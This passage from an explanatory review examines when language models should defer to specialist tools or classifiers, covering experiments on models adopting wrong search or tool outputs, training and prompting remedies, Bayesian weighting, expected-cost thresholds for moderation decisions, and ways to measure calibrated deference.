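Comparing reduced the adoption of wrong results most, but the models also rejected more correct ones. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points when the search was right and rose by at most 7.8 when it was wrong, so comparing improves overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of search results are wrong. Verifying gained 5.4 points with no loss of accuracy, although the extra calls take time and money. For arithmetic, verifying cut the adoption of wrong outputs from 40% to 30%, and accuracy with correct outputs stayed near 100%.

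Training did little better. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good responses, reduced accuracy with correct search results in all three models tested, even when the examples included models resisting false outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, reduced adoption in all three, but the largest reduction was only 4.7 points, from 83.1% to 78.4%, and it came with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy.

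Varlamov and colleagues set a stricter standard in advance. A remedy had to help a model keep its right answers without a detectable drop in how often it followed correct tools. Both training methods met this standard for the Llama and Gemma models but not for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuned Gemma kept 17 percentage points more of its right answers and also followed correct tools more often, so it had become better at telling when to follow a tool. In the calculation above, fine-tuning would raise Llama's right answers from about 380 to about 402.

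Fine-tuning instead made Mistral less likely to rely on tools, whether they were right or wrong. The share of its own right answers that it kept when the tool was wrong rose by 42 points, but its use of correct tool outputs fell by 28 points. If Mistral could answer as many questions on its own as Llama, its total of correct answers would fall from about 343 to 305. A benchmark that tested only resistance to false outputs would have ranked this result first.

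Prompts can also make a model ignore correct tools. Telling Llama to assess which source was more likely to be right raised the share of its own right answers that it kept by 32 points, but lowered the share of correct tools it followed by 9 points. Telling it to withhold its answer and flag the disagreement cut its use of correct tools from 88% to 24%.

Training a model to stand by its own answer apparently has the side effect of making it more likely to guess. The untreated models usually declined to answer when a tool returned an error message. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and remedy, the treated models declined less often after tool errors or on unanswerable questions.

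### Holding on to a wrong answer

A model can also give too much weight to its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which the model, Gemma, could see its own first answer. It then changed that answer in response to opposing advice only 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing its answer also made Gemma much more confident when there was no advice, although this gave it no new information.

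Gemma's average confidence after opposing advice was 0.30 below the Bayesian level when its answer was hidden and 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. The smaller gap mostly comes from two errors that partly cancel, rather than from good calibration. Kumaran and colleagues found that, after correcting for the boost Gemma got from seeing its own answer, it moved twice as far towards the adviser as it should have. A developer who logs a general model's answer before each call to a specialist should therefore probably keep that answer out of the prompt that contains the specialist's output.

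*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often language models abandoned correct answers for wrong information in a retrieved document, and how this depended on the size of the error and the model's initial confidence. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) had seven models answer from memory alone and then with tools alone, and had each model resolve any conflict between its two answers.

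One study of seven models measured "memory bias", meaning that a model kept its own answer although the tool-based one was right. It was 41.9% for GPT-4o and ranged from 16% to 51% across the models. GPT-4o's opposite bias, toward the tool-based answer, was almost identical at 41.7%. These figures need caution because the paper's formula for memory bias doesn't match its description in words, and a later passage uses the same number as a general measure of reliance on memory. A tool-based answer can also be wrong because the model called the tool badly. The study is decent evidence that models sometimes reject correct tool-based answers, but not of how often they do.

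*MemToC* gives a cleaner figure for small models, which failed to follow a correct tool in 7% to 14% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. The test did not show them their earlier answer, so the rate might be higher for an agent that settles on an answer before calling the tool.

### Invented errors and natural ones

Almost all these experiments use errors that a researcher invented, such as a false name, a scaled number or a fictitious adviser. These errors can fall on any question, including those the general model finds easiest. By contrast, a real specialist such as a toxicity classifier tends to fail on sarcasm or unfamiliar slang, which the general model may also find difficult. The tests may therefore contain more conflicts that a careful model could resolve than real use does.

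In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on natural errors. They gave Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that can process images, tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects, and asked for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The tool's output turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. In the rest, it didn't change whether the answer was right.

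The researchers then had another model check a sample of outputs against the images. In 309 cases, the tool was wrong and Qwen had been right beforehand. Qwen switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). The rate is a rough estimate, because two rounds of checking disagreed on 35% of the sample.

Liu and colleagues invented a detector output that denied the presence of an object in plain view. Qwen's average probability that the object was visible fell to 14%, from 99% when the output correctly reported the object. A prompt telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 46%.

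The two results aren't directly comparable, since one counts changed answers and the other measures a probability. One likely reason for the gap is that the invented output contradicted the exact fact in question, while a natural error may be a slightly misplaced box that is irrelevant to the answer. If so, tests with invented errors overstate how often a faulty tool harms a model's answers, but not how likely the model is to accept relevant errors.

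Wang and Vemuri's graph network did make natural errors, but the agent could check only the network's confidence and a warning score, not its past results. Giving a general model a real predictor's track record, and varying how good that record is, would test calibrated deference more directly than any of these studies.

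## What calibrated deference looks like in practice

After a general model combines its prior with a specialist's output, it still has to choose an action. The same probability can justify different actions, depending on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### From a probability to an action

Suppose a general model moderates a website. It can leave a comment up, delete it, or ask a human moderator, who always judges correctly. Leaving up a toxic comment costs 9 units, deleting a harmless one costs 4, and the moderator's time costs 2. If *p* is the probability that the comment is toxic, the expected costs are

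leave up: 9*p*

delete: 4(1 − *p*)

ask: 2.

Leaving the comment up has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is below 2/9 (about 0.22), and deleting it has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is above 0.50. Between those thresholds, the general model should ask. The table applies these thresholds to the probabilities worked out earlier for a comment with a prior of 20%.

| What the general model takes into account | Probability | Leave up | Delete | Ask | Best action |
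|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its prior only | 0.20 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 2.00 | Leave up |
| A flag, at the classifier's overall rates | 0.60 | 5.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 | Delete |
| A flag that overlaps with its own evidence | 0.47 | 4.23 | 2.12 | 2.00 | Ask |
| A flag, with a 50% chance of being inside the domain | 0.38 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 2.00 | Ask |
| A flag, certainly outside the domain | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 2.00 | Ask |

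Taken at face value, the flag justifies deleting the comment. If the model allows for either the evidence it shares with the predictor or doubt about the domain, the best action is to ask instead.

The best action can also differ from the best guess. At 0.47 the comment is probably harmless, but if no moderator were available, the general model should still delete it, because the expected loss from leaving it up would be twice as large. If the only options are to delete the comment or leave it up, the threshold for deleting is 4/13, or about 0.31.

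Doctors have had a version of this method since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the threshold calculated from the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment is about 2% to 3%. But most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. They may blame themselves more for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, or the calculations may leave out things that matter. The threshold also depends heavily on the patient. For hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, Boyles and colleagues estimated it at about 80% if the patient was stable and 3% if not.

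If doctors can't agree on such costs to within a factor of ten, whoever runs the website should set them rather than leave a general model to invent them.

### What a check is worth

The value of a check is how much it reduces the expected loss from the best available action, not counting the cost of the check itself. At a probability of 0.47, the best action without a moderator has an expected loss of 2.12. A moderator's answer removes that loss, so it is worth 2.12, slightly more than its cost of 2. At 0.60, it is worth only 1.60. It is worth most, 2.77, at 0.31, where leaving the comment up and deleting it are equally good. If a moderator's answer costs 3, the general model should never ask for one.

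There is no reason to run a check that can't change the decision, even if it is free. Suppose no moderator is on duty, and the general model estimates a 0.60 probability that a comment is toxic. It could call a second classifier that flags 70% of toxic comments and 40% of harmless ones. If this classifier doesn't flag the comment, the probability falls to 0.43, which is still above the 0.31 threshold for deletion. The general model would delete the comment either way. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* similarly advises doctors that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence treatment.

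The rule also applies to deciding whether to call the specialist. With no moderator on duty, a classifier that flags 90% of toxic comments and 15% of harmless ones can change the decision only if the general model's prior probability that the comment is toxic is between 7% and 79%. Below 7%, the general model would leave the comment up even after a flag, and above 79% it would delete it even without one.

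In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had language model agents use this kind of calculation to decide whether to ask the user a question. Across four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the calculation did at least as well as the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds. Because it includes the stakes, it doesn't have to be retuned when they change, as a fixed threshold does.

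### A procedure for each call

The following procedure assumes that an ordinary program runs the general model, stores its answers and does the arithmetic. Language models need this help because they are too easily swayed by worthless sources and give too little weight to reliability labels.

1. Record the prior. The general model gives a probability before the call, and the program keeps it out of the later prompt that contains the specialist's output. The program then replaces the stated number with the share of such answers that proved right in the past. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, made this kind of correction for a model answering factual questions, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029.
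2. Check the question and the domain. The general model compares what the specialist predicts with what the user needs to know, and the program estimates the chance that the case is inside the validity domain. The general model also lists any important facts that the specialist didn't receive, such as the rest of a thread.
3. Look up the record. The program finds how often this version of the specialist was right on similar cases in which the general model had given a similar answer.
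4. Combine the prior and the specialist's output, using Bayes' rule for a yes/no question or a weighted average for a quantity.
5. Choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The general model can accept the answer that the evidence now favors, pay for a check, or abstain and return the question to the user. Abstaining makes sense when every answer is too risky and no check is worth its price.
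6. Disclose any conflict. The user should learn what the general model first thought, what the specialist predicted, and why the final answer favors one of them.
7. Log the outcome when the truth becomes known.

For example, the earlier gaming message had a 48% chance of being toxic, given that a domain check labelled it "inside" and the classifier flagged it. The general model therefore sends it to a moderator, with a note that it had judged the message harmless and that the classifier may be unreliable on gaming chat.

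The facts listed in step 2 are the general model's broken-leg exceptions. A developer should log each type separately. If the general model is usually wrong when it decides that an insult is a quotation, the developer can stop it from overruling the classifier for that reason.

The log will be misleading if it covers only the cases that someone had a reason to check. Most of a classifier's misses are comments that nobody reviews. A developer therefore needs to have a small random sample checked too, including cases where the check can't affect the immediate decision, because these checks improve later decisions.

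### What the specialist has to return

If a classifier returns only the word "toxic", most of these steps are guesswork. A more useful specialist would supply the following, some with each answer and the rest in its documentation.

| Information | Use |
|---|---|
| A probability, and the base rate in the data used to calibrate it | Updating the prior without counting the base rate twice |
| An exact definition of what it predicts | Checking that it answers the right question |
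| A list of the inputs it used | Finding which facts are new evidence |
| Its version number | Matching it to the right track record |
| Counts of right and wrong predictions by type of case | Estimating error rates and their uncertainty |
| The features, distance and cutoff behind its domain check | Verifying that the case is inside |
| A refusal when it can't make a prediction | Avoiding a normal-looking answer to an impossible question |

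The developer still has to measure how often the specialist is right when it disagrees with the general model.

### A running record of reliability

*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a system that looks up and updates such a record automatically. A central language model answers questions with advice from six others. The system estimates each adviser's chance of being right, starting at 50%, and updates the estimate whenever it learns the correct answer to a question. The estimates depend on how the central model represents the question internally, so an adviser's estimate can rise for one kind of question without rising for another. The system estimates the central model's own chance of being right in the same way.

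Feng and colleagues use these estimates to reduce the attention that the central model pays to less reliable advisers, and to decide whether it should use any advice at all. Let *T* be the estimated reliability of the best adviser and κ the central model's chance of being right alone. Let ρ be its chance of being right with trustworthy advice, and δ the amount by which bad advice lowers its accuracy. It uses the advice if

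*T*ρ + (1 − *T*)(κ − δ) ≥ κ.

If good advice helps and bad advice hurts, a general model should use a specialist's advice when *T*, the share of that advice that is good, is at least δ ÷ (ρ + δ − κ). Here κ is the model's accuracy alone, ρ is its accuracy with good advice, and δ is how much bad advice lowers its accuracy. The more accurate the model is alone, the more reliable the specialist must be. If ρ is 0.85 and δ is 0.20, a model that is right 65% of the time alone should use advice when *T* is at least 0.50, but one that is right 75% of the time should use it only when *T* is at least 0.67.

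To test the system, the researchers replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of one central model, Qwen3-14B, on the harder of two question sets.

| Share of answers replaced | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Advice without a record | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Advice weighted by the record | 75.6% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
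| The same, with the option to ignore all advice | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Share of questions on which the full system used advice | 90% | 76% | 21% |

Nearly all the benefit came from knowing which adviser to trust when most of the advice was good, and from being able to ignore every adviser when all of it was bad. The system also needed little feedback to improve. Its accuracy clearly rose after it learned the right answers to about 170 questions, under 1% of the total.

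Its estimates were too high for bad advisers. Those who were almost always wrong still got a reliability of about 20%, because the formula assumes a fixed amount of noise. This did little damage, since the system only has to determine whether advice is better than no advice. The estimates also don't depend on the order of the outcomes. Feng and colleagues present this as a strength, but it is a more serious problem for software that changes. A success from last year counts as much as a failure from yesterday, so a specialist that broke in an update would lose trust slowly.

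### A confidence threshold for trusting code

Models can also trust their tools too little. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models trained to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. In 40% to 60% of the problems the models got wrong, their reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of these conflicts the models followed their reasoning. One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18.

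The proposed remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, scores the model's confidence as it wrote the code. For each token (piece of text) in the code, it takes the probability that the model gave its most likely next token, and the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the score is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the code's output. Otherwise, it tells the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. In a block of 50 tokens, a single token at 10% would pull the score just below the threshold, even if the model were certain about all the others.

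The method requires no training. It raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points over five sets of problems, and four of the models used 5% to 11% fewer tokens. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked well, but a much lower one made the models trust nearly everything and reduced accuracy. The gains were uneven, with about two thirds of SimpleTIR-7B's improvement coming from one of the five sets.

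This score suits code because a Python interpreter almost never makes a mistake, so a wrong output usually means the model wrote the wrong program. A specialist predictor can be wrong even when the general model calls it correctly. A similar score might catch badly formed calls to a specialist, but only the specialist's track record can show how often it is wrong on well-formed ones.

### Whether models choose well when they have the numbers

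In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested how LLMs choose actions separately from how they estimate reliability. They wrote 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about relying on, testing or helping imperfect partners. The prompts gave the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best action for each decision.

In one scenario, a partner does a small job of type X, a job of type Y, and then a large job of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good at it. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which would make the partner equally likely to be good or bad at X. A failure on the last job costs 12, and a guaranteed backup costs 3.5.

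If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises to 87.5%, and the update then lowers it to 72.5%. This gives the last job a 73.5% chance of success, so relying on the partner has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the cost of the backup. If the first job fails, the expected cost of relying on the partner for the last job is 5.88, and the backup is better. The result of job Y should make no difference. A general model should reason the same way about a specialist's track record.

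The table shows how often each model made all three decisions correctly. It also covers 74 scenarios that began with a choice of whether to pay for a test. The best choice was to skip the test in 32 of these and to buy one in 42.

| Model | All three decisions right | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
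| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 couldn't have reduced later costs. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced expected later costs by only 0.046. Models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action cost slightly more but revealed how good a partner was. Sol chose it every time, Sonnet chose it once, and Haiku never did.

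Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model. They also counted unreadable answers as errors, which lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Qwen. Sol's result still shows that a current model can make these decisions almost perfectly when it is given the probabilities.

For the other models, better probabilities alone may not be enough. In 24 scenarios, the researchers added the exact probability of each possible state of the partner to the prompt. Over 396 matched decisions by the seven models, this corrected 18 mistakes and introduced 10. In a simpler puzzle tested by Ding and colleagues, even an 8-billion-parameter model could follow the best policy once it had the probabilities. A developer should probably have the program, rather than the general model, calculate the expected loss of each action too.

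### How to measure success

A test of deference needs cases where both the general model and the specialist are right, where only the specialist is right, where only the general model is right, and where both are wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of people who take advice from AI, describes separate measures for relying on correct advice and for keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice.

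Overall accuracy can hide the difference between calibrated deference and simply deferring more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more detailed display of an AI system's advice raised people's share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because they became more willing to follow the advice, not because they got better at spotting bad advice. The system was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better still by always following it.

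*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between losses from deferring too often or too rarely and losses from deferring in the wrong cases. In the earlier example, always deferring to the classifier gave 900 right answers, and overruling it in 40 well-chosen cases gave 920. If 920 is the best possible score, a general model that never overrules the classifier loses 20 right answers by deferring too much. A model that overrules it in 40 cases but is right in only 7 of them scores 874. That model defers as often as it should but loses 46 right answers by overruling the classifier in the wrong cases.

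Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Regret is the expected loss from the chosen action minus that from the best one, given what the decision-maker knew at the time. If a moderator is available, deleting the comment with a 47% chance of being toxic and leaving it up are both mistakes, but deleting it has a regret of 0.12 and leaving it up has a regret of 2.23. In Chu and Huang's test, Gemini made 66 mistakes and GPT-6 Luna made 88, but Gemini's average regret was slightly higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

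The comparison most often missing from evaluations is with the same agent when its tools provide no information. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt and available actions the same and changed only what the tool returned. The agents could use search to answer factual questions from HotpotQA and check claims from FEVER, and a calculator to solve arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

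| Task and model | Accurate outputs | No information | Misleading outputs | Break-even share of accurate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

Every agent did far worse with misleading tools than with no information. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming that the outputs for each question are either all accurate or all misleading. On HotpotQA, Qwen would benefit from a search tool that was accurate for just over 44% of questions, but GPT-4o would need one that was accurate for 79%, because it answers more questions correctly without one.

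These are old models, and the misleading outputs continued throughout each task. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen scored 39.1, well above its score with no information. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 allowed steps when the outputs were misleading, so it may often have run out of steps while still searching rather than accepting the misleading results.

One safeguard rejected nearly all the misleading results that Qwen received, but Qwen's score improved only modestly because it then had to rely on its own weak knowledge. A general model in that position should abstain rather than express vague doubt. Qwen's early hedging was associated with failure.

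### Whether routine calls justify the expense

Most of the work in the seven steps is needed only once for each specialist, so a website that receives millions of comments a day doesn't have to repeat it for every comment. A developer can calculate the best action in advance for each combination of prior, classifier score and domain result, and store the answers in a table. Each call then needs one extra number from the general model, a domain check and a lookup.

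Many calls are also unnecessary. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search on a task about describing people and things, and 0.86 when it always searched. Choosing in hindsight when to search would have raised the score to 0.94 with searches on only 39% of the questions, though some of that gain is luck. Searching worsened 32% of the answers that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, already got right or nearly right without it. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the open models' internal activations to predict when a model needed help. The classifiers were generally more accurate than the models' own reports.

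Whether the remaining steps are worthwhile depends on the value of the information they provide. The table shows the total cost of handling 1,000 comments with a prior of 20%, using the costs given at the start and excluding the cost of the procedure.

| Situation | No classifier | Delete every flagged comment | Follow the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain, no overlap | 1,800 | 660 | 660 |
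| Inside the domain, overlapping evidence | 1,800 | 1,180 | 1,140 |
| Outside the domain | 1,800 | 2,160 | 1,680 |

If the general model always obeys a classifier outside the classifier's domain, it deletes so many harmless messages that it would do better with no classifier. Sending the flagged messages to a moderator instead saves 480 units per 1,000 out-of-domain messages. If one message in ten is out of domain, a reliable domain check is worth about 0.05 units per message. Correcting for overlap is worth 0.04 units per comment where overlap exists. Each figure is about 2% of the cost of asking a moderator, but a distance calculation and a table lookup should each cost far less than they save.
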